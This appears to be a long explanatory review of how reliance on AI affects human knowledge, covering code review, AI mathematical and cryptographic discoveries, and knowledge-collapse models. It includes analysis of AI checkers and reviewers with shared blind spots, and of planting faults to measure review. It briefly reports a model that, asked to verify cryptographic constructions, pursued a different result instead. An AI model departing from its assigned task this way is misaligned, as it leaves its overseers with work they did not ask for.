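| Share of pull requests | Before the increase | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. Reviewers coped mainly by approving more changes without comment. The company also let AI tools approve some changes, but that kind of checking has its own problems.

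Other organisations show a similar trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations, many of them AI developers. People reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, typically by about eight percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024. The figure for changes without detectable AI use was 46%, so attention to these changes also fell sharply. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, most changes made by a person with an AI closed without explicit review.

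Yet *reverts* (changes that cancel an earlier change) fell slightly as a share of all pull requests at the company He and colleagues studied. If AI had introduced many faults that broke things quickly and visibly, reverts would probably have risen, so this is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It also suggests that much of the earlier human review was not preventing the kind of mistake that leads to a revert.

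Reverts are a much weaker measure of the mistakes that nobody notices. Developers revert a change only when it is faulty, somebody discovers the fault, and they decide to cancel the change instead of repairing it. If 4% of changes are faulty and developers discover and revert half of them, the revert rate is 2%. It is still 2% if 8% are faulty and they discover and revert only a quarter. So when developers check less, errors can increase without raising the revert rate. A rapid rise in new work can also hold the rate down for a while, because some faults take time to appear.

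The company's other records are inconclusive. Bug fixes per developer grew faster than pull requests as a whole, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a fix than with a new feature. That again counts against quick, visible failures, but it doesn't rule out security holes that nobody has yet exploited, or code that works today but will be hard to change later. Such faults are like badly prepared manioc, whose effects appear long after the cook has judged the recipe a success.

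A company could measure its checking more directly by adding known faults to some proposed changes before review, as Shaw and Nave planted errors in their assistant. It would remove the faults before release. The share of faults that reviewers passed would estimate *m*. The company could also include changes it already knew were sound, and the share of those that reviewers rejected would estimate *r*, which matters more as AI-written code improves.

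## When the AI finds things out for itself

In Le's model, everything new in the training text comes from people, and the AI only repeats it. That assumption is no longer safe. AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go without any human games, and by late 2026 AI systems had solved mathematical problems that people had been unable to solve for decades. If an AI can produce new knowledge, perhaps everybody else can scrounge and still do well.

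To test this in the running example, let *g* be the part of the training text that reports the AI's own findings. Assume for now that these findings are right, that they cover whatever people ask about, and that they replace text that would otherwise have repeated old answers. If a share *h* of people still find out for themselves, the fresh fraction is

*f* = *g* + *h*

and the AI's accuracy follows from the same formula as before. The best share for people, calculated as before, becomes

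*h* = [√(*u*(1 + (1 − *u*)*g*)/*c*) − *u*] / (1 − *u*) − *g*,

or zero if this is negative. With *c* = 0.3 and *u* = 0.05:

| AI's own fresh fraction (*g*) | Equilibrium share of people finding out | Accuracy of the AI | Mean payoff at equilibrium | Best share | Mean payoff at best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 70% | 0.70 | 38% | 0.81 |
| 0.06 | 6% | 70% | 0.70 | 33% | 0.82 |
| 0.12 | almost none | 70% | 0.70 | 28% | 0.83 |
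| 0.20 | none | 79% | 0.79 | 22% | 0.85 |
| 0.30 | none | 85% | 0.85 | 13% | 0.87 |
| 0.50 | none | 90% | 0.90 | none | 0.90 |
| 1 | none | 95% | 0.95 | none | 0.95 |

Until *g* reaches 12%, the AI's discoveries don't raise people's mean payoff, which stays at 0.70. Each percentage point that the AI contributes lets 1% of people stop finding things out for themselves. The share of people who are right falls from 74% to 70%, because those who stopped had always been right.

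When *g* is above 12%, the paradox disappears. Individuals no longer gain by finding things out for themselves, but the AI keeps improving because it doesn't stop finding things out when copying becomes more attractive. The population would still do better if some people kept finding things out for themselves, but this benefit shrinks as *g* rises and reaches zero at about 46%. Even an AI that finds everything out again for each release is right only 95% of the time, because some facts change before people use it.

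This result depends heavily on the AI's findings being right. If only 90% of them are, the accuracy of an AI with *g* = 0.5 drops from 90% to 81%. If fewer than about 77% are right, its accuracy falls below 70%, and some people have to start finding things out for themselves again. So it matters how people can tell whether an AI's discovery is true.

### Discoveries and how people confirmed them

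The most impressive examples are in mathematics. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) mention that AI agents have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, and that some of the people who prompted an AI to a new result had no formal mathematical expertise. These people can't vouch for the result, so the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

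One discovery concerns two standard problems in computer science. In 3SUM, a program must decide whether any three of *n* numbers add up to zero. In all-pairs shortest paths, it must find the shortest route between every two points in an *n*-point network. The textbook methods take about *n*<sup>2</sup> and *n*<sup>3</sup> steps. After decades without a substantial improvement, researchers hypothesized that none was possible and used this hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard too.

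Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refute the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses with an algorithm that Anthropic's model Claude discovered. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal version of the model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions whose security depended on a related problem being hard to solve. The model instead found a faster way to solve that problem. It worked without human input in a single session and produced 16 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

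Known methods translate both problems into multiplying two large tables of numbers, but only a few entries of the result are needed. Fast multiplication methods compute every entry by splitting the task into smaller and smaller pieces. The new algorithm saves time by skipping each piece that contributes only to unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other formulas, without success.

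The evidence for this is the proof, since nobody could confirm it by timing a program. The exponent for 3SUM falls from 2 to 1.9992, which for a million numbers would save about 1% of the steps, and the algorithm's enormous fixed overheads would far outweigh that saving. Anthropic sent the algorithm to the two researchers in September 2026, and by October they had simplified and extended it. An Anthropic model then rewrote the main results, and everything they rely on, for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed logical rules.

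The discovery also put other answers out of date. For example, the 3SUM hypothesis had given people a reason to believe that no method could be much faster at deciding whether three of *n* points lie on a line. There is still no faster method, but that reason for thinking one impossible no longer holds, and older textbooks and AI models will still give it. An AI that makes many discoveries may raise the rate of change in its field. If *u* doubled to 0.10 in the running example, *g* would have to exceed 26%, rather than 12%, before people could stop finding things out for themselves without loss.

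### Half an hour against a quarter of a century

Another discovery corrected a story that people had passed on for years. A widely used family of cryptographic standards, adopted in the United States in 2000, depends on numbers called seeds. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected that it had chosen them to hide a weakness. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best available explanation was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had made them by scrambling a joke such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

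Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, reports that an Anthropic employee asked an internal Claude model where the seeds came from, without mentioning the joke. The model reportedly solved it in under 30 minutes. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started with the clock time, so anyone who started from the story and tried one joke after another was bound to fail.

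Checking the answer was easy. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes writing a new program to repeat the procedure. If the generator starts with the time 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd candidate is the seed of P-256, one of the standard curves. A seed is 20 bytes long, so the probability that any one candidate would match it by chance is about 1 in 10<sup>48</sup>.

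This also makes deliberate tampering very hard to believe. Even if the NSA had been free to pick any second in 1997 and 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, it would have had only about a billion choices. The best-known scenario for hiding a weakness needed about 10<sup>21</sup>. The match proves where the published seeds came from, but the procedure yields roughly twice as many valid seeds as the agency published, and the omission of the others remains unexplained.

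### What a proof leaves open

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, a leading way of protecting data against future quantum computers, including a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. Number 10's blog post *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) notes that four papers come with Lean proofs, but that a correct formal proof doesn't by itself establish every claim in a paper. Lean checks that a statement follows from its assumptions, but somebody still has to read the statement and decide whether it means what the paper claims.

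Somebody also has to work out the consequences of a discovery. Anthropic gave the results to several outside cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before publication. Their conclusions appear in the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG)'s *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The new attack needs vastly more computation against the current US standards than previously known attacks, which were already far out of reach. It matters because it means that making the standards larger would add much less security than cryptographers had believed. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) likewise reports that reviewers consider current data safe.

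CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon, so its reassurance may go out of date. The attack exploits extra algebraic structure in the kind of lattices that the current standards use. Other systems use lattices without that structure, and Anthropic said that it had found no better attack on these using ordinary or quantum computers. Some of its other results strengthen the theoretical basis of these systems. The cryptographers treat all this as meaningful evidence that such systems can withstand quantum computers, but an unsuccessful search does not prove it. Anyone can check an attack once it has been found, but to check an unsuccessful search they would have to repeat it, and even then they could not be sure that no better attack exists.

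### When the answer key is wrong

Chandra and colleagues tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physics. Experts supplied the problems along with their own solutions, and most had been turned into questions with numerical answers that are hard to guess. A world expert would typically need about a day or less to solve one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right at an average cost of $2.33.

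The organisers at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When the experts looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra had been right on all of these answers. In terms of the check with error rates *m* and *r*, this was the error of rejecting right answers, which becomes the main problem once a source is nearly always right.

Each of these rechecks happened because Astra's answer differed from an expert's. If both had made the same mistake, their answers would have matched and probably passed. Some experts had also used AI tools to prepare their solutions, so the two answers were not always independent.

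The experiment also shows that an AI can closely mix copying with finding things out. Astra solved 46 problems without access to the web. Many of them depend on formulas from the research literature, so it had evidently memorised much of that literature, and it combined the copied formulas with new calculations. Weaker systems sometimes only copied. When one problem required adapting a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four, two of the systems used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

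### Where a cheap check exists

In all these cases, confirming the answer took far less effort than finding it. A proof assistant can check a finished proof, a short program can regenerate a seed, and an organiser can compare two numbers. The checks also produce evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the AI, and everyone can use a single published check.

Even in physics, this covers only part of the work. Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation with a definite answer comes late in research, after somebody has built a theory, chosen a question and made it precise. They have found current agents poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the first is too hard, but acknowledge that other researchers' experience may differ.

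Many everyday questions have no easy check of this kind. The family in Guizhou needed to know about the particular mushrooms in their kitchen, and a photograph left out the details that mattered. An AI that reads today's recall list for morels is copying, even if it reads the list a second before answering, because people had to test the morels and officials had to publish the batch numbers first.

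Other questions take time to answer, however much computing power an AI has. A shortcut in preparing manioc may cause nerve damage years later, so somebody has to monitor the health of the people who eat it. Much of the evidence about whether a new medicine makes you drowsy, or whether you would be happier in another job, comes from your own life. You have to supply those observations, though an AI may help you notice a pattern in them.

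An average value of *g* can hide this difference. Suppose an AI finds out everything afresh in half of all subjects and nothing in the other half, so *g* averages 0.5. In the first half, it is right 95% of the time and nobody needs to find anything out. In the second, the old equilibrium remains, with 12% of people finding things out for themselves and a mean payoff of 0.70. The overall mean payoff is 0.83, lower than the 0.90 in the table. Even major discoveries in mathematics therefore do little to reduce the human effort needed for recall lists.

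People may also misjudge which half they are in. Someone who has seen an AI solve a famous problem may trust it more about mushrooms, although its success in one field is weak evidence of its reliability in the other.

### An AI as the checker

If people have too little time to check what an AI tells them, another AI could do it. This is attractive because, in the earlier figures, reducing the payoff lost to each check from 0.20 to 0.01 raises the mean payoff from 0.71 to 0.98. An AI that checked every answer in the background could reduce the loss that far, and boredom would not make it careless.

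AI can also be good at checking people's work. Astra's disagreements exposed mistakes that experts had missed, at a cost of less than $3 a problem. Alman and Vassilevska Williams used Claude to check mathematical details throughout their work.

An AI can take part in a check in two ways. It can build a test that something else carries out, as when a model writes a proof for Lean or a program that somebody runs. The model may be biased in favour of its own answer, but this hardly matters because Lean rejects an invalid step whoever wrote it. The AI can also give its own opinion of an answer, in which case the check is only as good as what the AI already knows.

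Le similarly distinguishes filters that test machine-written training text against the world from filters that keep whatever resembles what the system already has. Le tried the second kind with OPT-125m, the small language model from the earlier experiments. In each of ten generations, the model wrote twice as much text as needed, and Le kept the half that the model rated most likely. At the end, only 5% of the original rare words were left in the training text, compared with 57% when Le kept a random half. Keeping the likeliest text removed more rare words because a model assigns a low probability to rare knowledge, which it has seldom seen.

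That was a tiny model rating plausibility, and a large one asked to look for errors would do much better. The source of its information would still be a problem. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* that when one AI judges another, there is "no external ground truth". If a model has learned a false belief in training, asking it again or having copies of it vote will usually produce the same belief. They add that a checker can compare a citation with its source, but that much of what a model learns, such as habits of reasoning and rules of thumb, comes from things people never wrote down as explicit claims. A checker has no document to compare these with.

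Le also cites a result by Yi and colleagues that a verifier can raise a model only to the verifier's own level. For example, suppose a verifier has the wrong answer to one question in ten and accepts only answers that match its own. A model that learns from the accepted answers can approach 90% accuracy, however poor it was at first, but it can't exceed 90% because the verifier rejects the right answers to the remaining tenth of the questions. A model that was already 95% accurate could get worse.

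### Two checkers with the same blind spot

Using several AI checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose that an AI gives 10,000 answers, of which 500 are wrong, and that each checker misses 30% of the wrong ones. If two checkers err independently, both miss a wrong answer with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If their misses have a correlation of ρ, the probability is

*m*<sup>2</sup> + ρ*m*(1 − *m*).

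To picture a correlation of 0.5, imagine that the checkers judge half of the wrong answers identically, so that they all catch an error or all miss it, and judge the other half independently:

| Checkers | Wrong answers that get past all of them |
|---|---|
| One | 150 |
| Two, independent | 45 |
| Two, with a correlation of 0.5 | 98 |
| Ten, with a correlation of 0.5 | 75 |

The second independent checker catches 105 errors that the first missed, and a correlated one catches about half as many. Adding more correlated checkers soon makes little difference. Even ten of them let through more errors than two independent ones, because they all miss the same 75.

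The value of 0.5 is an assumption. Kuhle cites a study that suggests language models often share mistakes, but it measured how models answer questions, not how often they overlook the same error in somebody else's answer.

Shared mistakes do even more damage when they persist from one generation to the next. In the running example, suppose everybody uses a free AI checker, finds out for themselves when it rejects an answer, and otherwise accepts the answer. The checker never rejects a right answer, but misses 30% of wrong ones. If it misses them at random, an outdated answer that slips through once will probably be caught next time, and the mean payoff is 0.96. If it always misses errors about the same 30% of facts, nobody ever replaces the old answers about those facts, so in the long run they are all wrong. The mean payoff is then 0.69, slightly less than if everybody had ignored the AI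 and found out for themselves. In both cases, the checker misses an average of 30% of wrong answers from outside.

A checker may also share blind spots with the AI that gave the answer. The imperfect checker described earlier, who misses 30% of wrong answers, improves on a source as long as the source is right less than 94.2% of the time. Suppose instead that the checker is a model trained on much the same text as the source, and that it misses 80% of the source's mistakes. With everything else unchanged, its checking does more harm than good once the source is right more than 82% of the time.

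This affects how a company should measure its AI reviewers. If engineers plant faults they invented in a program, an AI reviewer may catch most of them and still miss the faults that AI-written code usually contains. Engineers would get a better test by planting mistakes that the coding AI made earlier and that people or program failures later exposed.

Models from different developers should share fewer errors, but they may still have learned the same error from the same web pages. Giving the checker information that the first AI didn't have can help more. For the packet of morels, a second copy of the same model that reads today's recall list is a better check than another developer's model that relies only on its training.

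## Whether reliance on AI shrinks what people know

In the running example, the mean payoff cannot stay below 0.70 for long because people can find out for themselves. Two models from 2026 have no such floor, and in both, AI can leave people worse off than they were without it.

### When advice replaces learning

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) divides the knowledge a person needs to make a good decision into two kinds. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is the same for everybody. Specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms, concerns a single case. In the model, specific knowledge is worth nothing without general knowledge. A doctor who has noted every symptom but doesn't understand the disease can't treat it.

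Effort produces both kinds of knowledge. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about her patient and also something that may help other doctors. Her contribution to general knowledge is too small to affect her own results, so she ignores it when she decides how hard to work. If an AI gives her good advice about the patient, she has less reason to work through the case, and other doctors lose her contribution.

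Write *X* for the precision of general knowledge, which is one divided by the variance of the error in what the community believes. From one generation to the next it follows

1/*X*<sub>t+1</sub> = 1/(*X*<sub>t</sub> + λ*E*<sub>t</sub>) + Σ<sup>2</sup>.

Here *E*<sub>t</sub> is everyone's total effort, and λ is the precision that each unit of effort adds. Σ<sup>2</sup> measures how far the truth drifts between generations, so it corresponds to the rate of change *u*.

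Suppose that *X* is 4 and Σ<sup>2</sup> is 0.05. If effort adds 1, precision rises to 5, so the variance falls to 0.20. Drift then raises the variance to 0.25, which returns *X* to 4. If effort adds only half as much, *X* falls to 3.7 after one generation, and it would settle at about 2.9 if people kept up that effort. But people make less effort as general knowledge shrinks, because their specific knowledge is then worth less.

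### When the decline feeds on itself

Acemoglu and colleagues use the term *knowledge collapse* for a decline in human knowledge that continues until no general knowledge is left. Model collapse, by contrast, happens to an AI. Whether a small stock of knowledge disappears depends on how sharply people cut their effort.

The model sets the cost of effort *e* at *e*<sup>α</sup>/α, where α is greater than 1. A 1% fall in the reward for effort lowers effort by about 1/(α − 1) per cent. Effort therefore responds strongly to the reward when α is close to 1, but hardly at all when α is large, because the cost of extra effort then rises steeply.

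When *X* is small, keeping it steady takes effort roughly proportional to *X*<sup>2</sup>. The reward for effort is proportional to the chance that general knowledge is accurate enough to use, which for small *X* is roughly proportional to √*X*. People therefore choose effort proportional to

*X*<sup>1/(2(α − 1))</sup>.

When α − 1 is below 1/4, this exponent is above 2, so effort shrinks faster than the effort needed does, and the remaining knowledge disappears.

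Suppose *X* falls to a quarter of an already low level. The reward for effort halves, and keeping *X* at the new level takes a sixteenth of the earlier effort. With α = 1.2, people cut their effort to 1/32, less than the sixteenth needed, so *X* keeps falling. With α = 1.5, they cut it only to a quarter, and *X* recovers.

The AI's accuracy doesn't appear in this condition, but it determines how much knowledge a community must start with to avoid collapse. When α − 1 is below 1/4 and the AI is not too accurate, knowledge settles at a high level if it starts above some threshold and collapses if it starts below. A more accurate AI lowers the level at which knowledge settles and raises the threshold. Once the two meet, knowledge collapses from any starting point, so a small improvement in the AI can cause a very large loss of knowledge.

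### Why a better adviser can do harm

AI can also make people worse off when effort responds too weakly for a trap to exist. The following figures use the model's formulas with illustrative values. A belief counts as right if it is within one unit of the truth. A decision is worth 1 if both parts are right and 0 otherwise. The precision of a person's specific knowledge starts at 1, and effort *e* raises it by *e*. Everyone's effort together adds 100*e* to *X*. Drift is 0.1 and α is 2.

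| Specific part right without any effort | Effort compared with no AI | General part right | Specific part right | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% (no AI) | 100% | 99% | 73% | 0.70 |
| 84% | 48% | 99% | 85% | 0.84 |
| 95% | 13% | 95% | 96% | 0.91 |
| 99.7% | 0.5% | 67% | 99.7% | 0.67 |
| 99.97% | 0.03% | 38% | 99.97% | 0.38 |

(The 0.70 in the top row matches the running example only by coincidence.)

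AI advice helps a great deal at first. When people halve their effort, general knowledge declines little because it was plentiful. But once advice is right 95% of the time, better advice can add only a few percentage points, while each further loss of general knowledge does more harm than the last. The mean payoff therefore peaks at an intermediate accuracy. Each person is right to take the better advice, since one person's refusal would make no noticeable difference to what the community knows.

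Better pooling of human knowledge always helps in this model, because the same effort then adds more to *X*, and a higher *X* gives people more reason to make an effort. If ten times as many people shared what they learned, the payoff in the 99.7% row would rise from 0.67 to 0.92. But in very large communities, the accuracy at which AI starts to do harm rises slowly, with the logarithm of the number of people who share.

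Acemoglu and colleagues also consider having a regulator add random noise to the AI's advice. In the example, if noise lowered the accuracy from 99.7% to 95%, the mean payoff would first fall from 0.67 to 0.64, because people would get worse advice while general knowledge was still poor. It would rise to 0.82 a generation later and settle at 0.91. If knowledge had already fallen below the threshold for collapse, the best policy in the model would be to withhold the advice entirely until knowledge recovered, then allow it up to a limit. Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by the average payoff over an unlimited future. The generations who go without advice have no weight in that average, so this remedy looks better in the model than it would to them.

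The worse outcome comes from assuming that nobody can obtain general knowledge alone. In Rogers' model, someone who finds things out for herself needs nobody else, but in this model even the most hardworking doctor achieves nothing if her community has forgotten medicine. The assumption fits a recipe like the one for nardoo much better than it fits a recall list, which anybody can read.

### When somebody else bears the cost

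Baumann and colleagues remove the floor differently, by making each person's payoff depend on a partner's work. In one of their numerical examples, a person's own work adds 2.25 to each partner's payoff and subtracts 2 from that person's, so two people who both do their own work end up with 2.5 each. Using AI subtracts only 1.5, but the AI's work gets worse as more people use it. If a share *x* of people use it, its work adds only 2.25 − *x* to each partner's payoff.

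Someone who switches to AI saves 0.5 and loses *x*, so people keep switching until *x* reaches 0.5. But their partner also loses 0.5 and saves nothing from the switch. Half the population now imposes this loss, so the mean payoff falls from 2.5 to 2.25. Baumann and colleagues prove that the mean always falls if people settle at a stable mixture of AI use and human work, as long as AI takes less effort and people would have done the work without it.

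In Baumann and colleagues' example, the mean payoff ends below where it began because partners bear half of the damage. The decline in the AI's quality is not enough to cause this on its own. If each person's work affected only their own payoff, people would still switch until half used AI, but the mean would end exactly where it began. Le's AI also gets worse as more people rely on it, and the mean payoff in that model only returns to 0.70.

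They conclude that, for such work, society would be better off with no AI at all. This is true only if people can use AI as much as they like. By their formulas, the best outcome in the example occurs when an eighth of people use AI, which gives a mean payoff of 2.53, slightly higher than without it. People instead settle at four times that share. The same ratio holds for any values that give a stable mixture, provided quality declines linearly.

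The results are much better for work that people would otherwise leave undone. If a person's own work adds only 1.75 for each partner but still takes effort worth 2, nobody does it and the mean payoff is 0. With AI, a quarter of people contribute and the mean payoff rises to 0.375. Automatic meeting transcripts might be an example.

Habits can spread the harm from one kind of work to another. In a version with two tasks, people must use the same method for routine work, where AI helps, and for creative work, where it hurts. AI lowers the mean payoff by 0.12 if people do only creative work, but by 0.75 if they spend 56% of their time on routine work, because the routine work then leads everybody to use AI for both. If routine work takes more than 62.5% of their time, AI raises the mean payoff, since without it people would do neither task.

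None of these numbers comes from measurements. The model also assumes that AI work is never better than human work, which is no longer true for some of the mathematics described earlier.

### Does effort really respond that strongly?

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, criticise both the model by Acemoglu and colleagues and the way people have summarised it online. They point out that the model does not prove that AI will destroy human knowledge. In the model, knowledge collapses only if the effort people put into learning responds strongly to the reward for it, and nobody has measured how strongly it does. Doctors, lawyers and engineers may keep learning even when a machine gives good answers, because they have licences and reputations to protect and can be held legally liable.

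This is a good reason to doubt that a trap exists in medicine, but a weaker reason to expect no harm. Kallel and El Louadi suggest that if effort responds weakly, the best accuracy is at or near the highest possible. Acemoglu and colleagues prove otherwise, at least where people start with a reasonable idea of their own case. The mean payoff then falls towards zero as AI advice becomes perfect, even when α − 1 is above 1/4. In the table, a 1% fall in the reward lowers effort by only about 1%, yet the most accurate AI still leaves people far worse off.

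Another of their proposals tests Le's model, which predicts declining AI accuracy, rather than their own. They say their model predicts worse AI advice once shared knowledge has shrunk, and that advice which stayed good would count against it. But in their equations, the AI's accuracy about specific cases never changes, and people do badly because they can no longer make use of good advice.

The strongest objection critics raise to the claim that reliance on AI shrinks what people know is that AI can add to general knowledge. AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures are available to every biologist. AI can also help a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report, so that the same effort adds more to what others know. And people may use the time they save to solve harder problems and share the solutions.

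Acemoglu and colleagues anticipated part of this. In an extension, AI-generated data adds a fixed amount τ<sub>syn</sub> to the precision of general knowledge in each generation:

1/*X*<sub>t+1</sub> = 1/(*X*<sub>t</sub> + λ*E*<sub>t</sub> + τ<sub>syn</sub>) + Σ<sup>2</sup>.

General knowledge can then never fall to zero. The paper emphasises that more accurate advice still discourages people and lowers general knowledge, but the size of the effect changes a great deal. In the last row of the table, the mean payoff is 0.38. If the AI adds just a twentieth of what people added before it arrived, the payoff rises to 0.90, because a little new knowledge makes a large difference when there is almost none.

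AI may also pool human knowledge better than people did before. In another extension, the number of people who effectively share what they learn grows exponentially with the AI's accuracy. If the growth rate is below 1/(2(α − 1)), or 0.5 in the example, general knowledge still disappears as advice becomes perfect. Above that rate, better pooling could outweigh the lost effort.

Kallel and El Louadi doubt that anybody would deliberately make AI advice worse, because no developer gains from degrading its own product. They prefer to strengthen the pooling of human knowledge, which also does better in the original model because it raises the payoff without taking good advice away from anyone. They add that people had similar fears about writing and printing, though they accept that AI differs because it replaces some of the reasoning.

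### Fewer questions in public

Researchers testing these models want to know how much people find out, but they usually observe only what people publish. Someone who stops posting questions may have stopped working on such problems, solved them without telling anyone, or asked somewhere else.

Withholding answers can reduce an AI's accuracy as much as not looking for them. Suppose people in Le's model who find something out write about it half as often as everyone else. If 12% of people still find out and machines write none of the training text, the AI's accuracy falls from 70% to 55%. To bring it back to 70%, 22% of people would have to find out.

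The best-known evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers publicly answer each other's questions. In 2024, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs reported that activity there fell by about a quarter relative to similar sites in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. According to *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026), posts about the most widely used programming languages fell most.

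Activity on Stack Overflow has since fallen much further. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives monthly counts of new questions from the site's public database. The count peaked at 207,169 in March 2014 and had dropped to 109,120 by November 2022, 17,915 by December 2024 and 969 by September 2026.

The decline therefore started long before ChatGPT, and many programmers blame moderators who quickly closed beginners' questions. But the number of questions fell by about 7% a year before the release and has fallen by about 71% a year since. At the earlier rate, the site would still have had roughly 82,000 questions in September 2026.

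Losing easy questions might not matter much, because most people who ask them only want to copy an answer that already exists. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, had an AI sort 54,600 Python questions by difficulty. Basic questions made up about a third before ChatGPT and less than 7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Easy questions declined mainly in subjects the site had already covered thoroughly.

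Han and colleagues conclude that complex knowledge persists, but their percentages are shares of a rapidly shrinking total. If the whole site changed in the same way as its Python section, advanced questions fell from about 16,000 a month to about 2,200. Most advanced questions have also disappeared, though more slowly than easier ones.

Some of the new answers may be copied from AI. In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) compared the years before and after ChatGPT's release. After the release, people who had mainly asked questions asked less and answered more. Their answers became more similar to ChatGPT's, and a smaller share of them satisfied the person who had asked. People who had mainly answered questions wrote fewer answers but had more success with them, and they asked more about new topics. A count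 of answers wouldn't show that this second group was probably the only one adding much that the AI didn't already have.

### Who is leaving?

The loss may be worse in the long run if it falls on people who would have become experts. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026), a blog post, describes a study of seven sites in the Stack Exchange network, which includes Stack Overflow. On the sites where AI answers best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by nearly half after ChatGPT's release, while committed regulars hardly changed. Newcomers usually start by asking a basic question and only later answer other people's.

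Yet an Auckland study of 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors found that the most highly rated ones were leaving disproportionately, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). Both findings could be true, since the studies cover different sites and periods.

Experts may also leave for reasons unrelated to AI. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) examines a smaller site in the same network, used by programmers who work with the Ethereum blockchain. Questions there fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, and the typical wait for a first answer rose from 3.4 hours to 12.8. But the share of accepted answers from the most highly rated users had already fallen from 53.5% in 2020 to 10.9% in 2022. ChatGPT was released in late 2022, so it can't have caused most of that fall.

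### Less sharing or a move elsewhere?

Stack Overflow's managers, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), say that critics mistake a change in how people reach knowledge for a loss of the knowledge itself. In a survey by the company, 64% of respondents said they visited the site less often for simple questions, but developers also reported using it to ask harder questions and verify AI answers. The company adds that its content trains AI models and reaches programmers through other tools.

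The survey was large, with 30,903 responses (Stack Overflow, *Developer Survey 2026*, 2026), though people who have abandoned the site were probably less likely to answer. The argument about access is reasonable for old answers, but a new version of a program needs new ones, and a site with under a thousand questions a month produces few of them.

Somebody may still be finding those answers in private. An AI agent finds something out when it tries several repairs and runs the program after each, and so does a programmer who tests its suggestion. Cornelißen notes that the solution then stays in one person's chat history, and five colleagues may ask the same question and get five slightly different answers. A public thread had a date, and often a comment warning that the solution no longer worked. The Stack Overflow figures are therefore strong evidence that people share less in public, but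 only weak evidence that fewer answers are being found.

In some places, people have not stopped asking one another for help. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compares 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice, on subjects such as law or money, with 90 hobby communities where AI is a poor substitute. Between the winter and spring before ChatGPT's release and the same months a year later, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities. The data rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4%. The share of posts written by AI rose only two or three percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones, which is too little to offset a large loss of human-written posts.

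Ibrahim and Zaki also ran their analysis for 66 pretend release dates before ChatGPT existed. They found apparent effects as large as the published ones, because some communities were already growing faster than others. For instance, posts in communities for idle curiosity fell by 18.3% after the real release, but these communities had already been shrinking by about 18% a year.

This makes the early 25% estimate for Stack Overflow less certain, since the site had its own long decline. But such a slow decline can't explain a 99% fall in under four years. The main Reddit comparison ends in May 2023, when far fewer people used AI, so it can't be used to judge whether people still ask as much today.

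### Reading and editing Wikipedia

Wikipedia offers clearer evidence of a decline in reading than in writing. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) compares articles that resemble what ChatGPT would write with articles that don't. The similar articles lost views relative to the others. They may also have received fewer edits, but the paper calls this result inconclusive. Acemoglu and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that people both read and write less where ChatGPT is a good substitute, which overstates its finding about writing.

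*Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) found a slight fall in page views of Wikipedia articles on some scientific subjects in late 2024, but did not establish that AI caused it. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) describes findings that AI makes it easier for new editors to start but also raises the standard that other editors expect of them.

A drop in Wikipedia views mostly shows that people are getting the same facts elsewhere. A reader who switches from Wikipedia to a chatbot is still copying. The switch would reduce knowledge if fewer readers meant fewer people who notice and correct mistakes. Edits therefore matter more here than views, but the evidence on edits is still weak.

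### Can people still do it alone?

Posts and page views don't measure what people can do. A loss of skill can stay hidden while the AI works well, as in Collins and colleagues' simulation, so researchers have to take the AI away to detect the loss.

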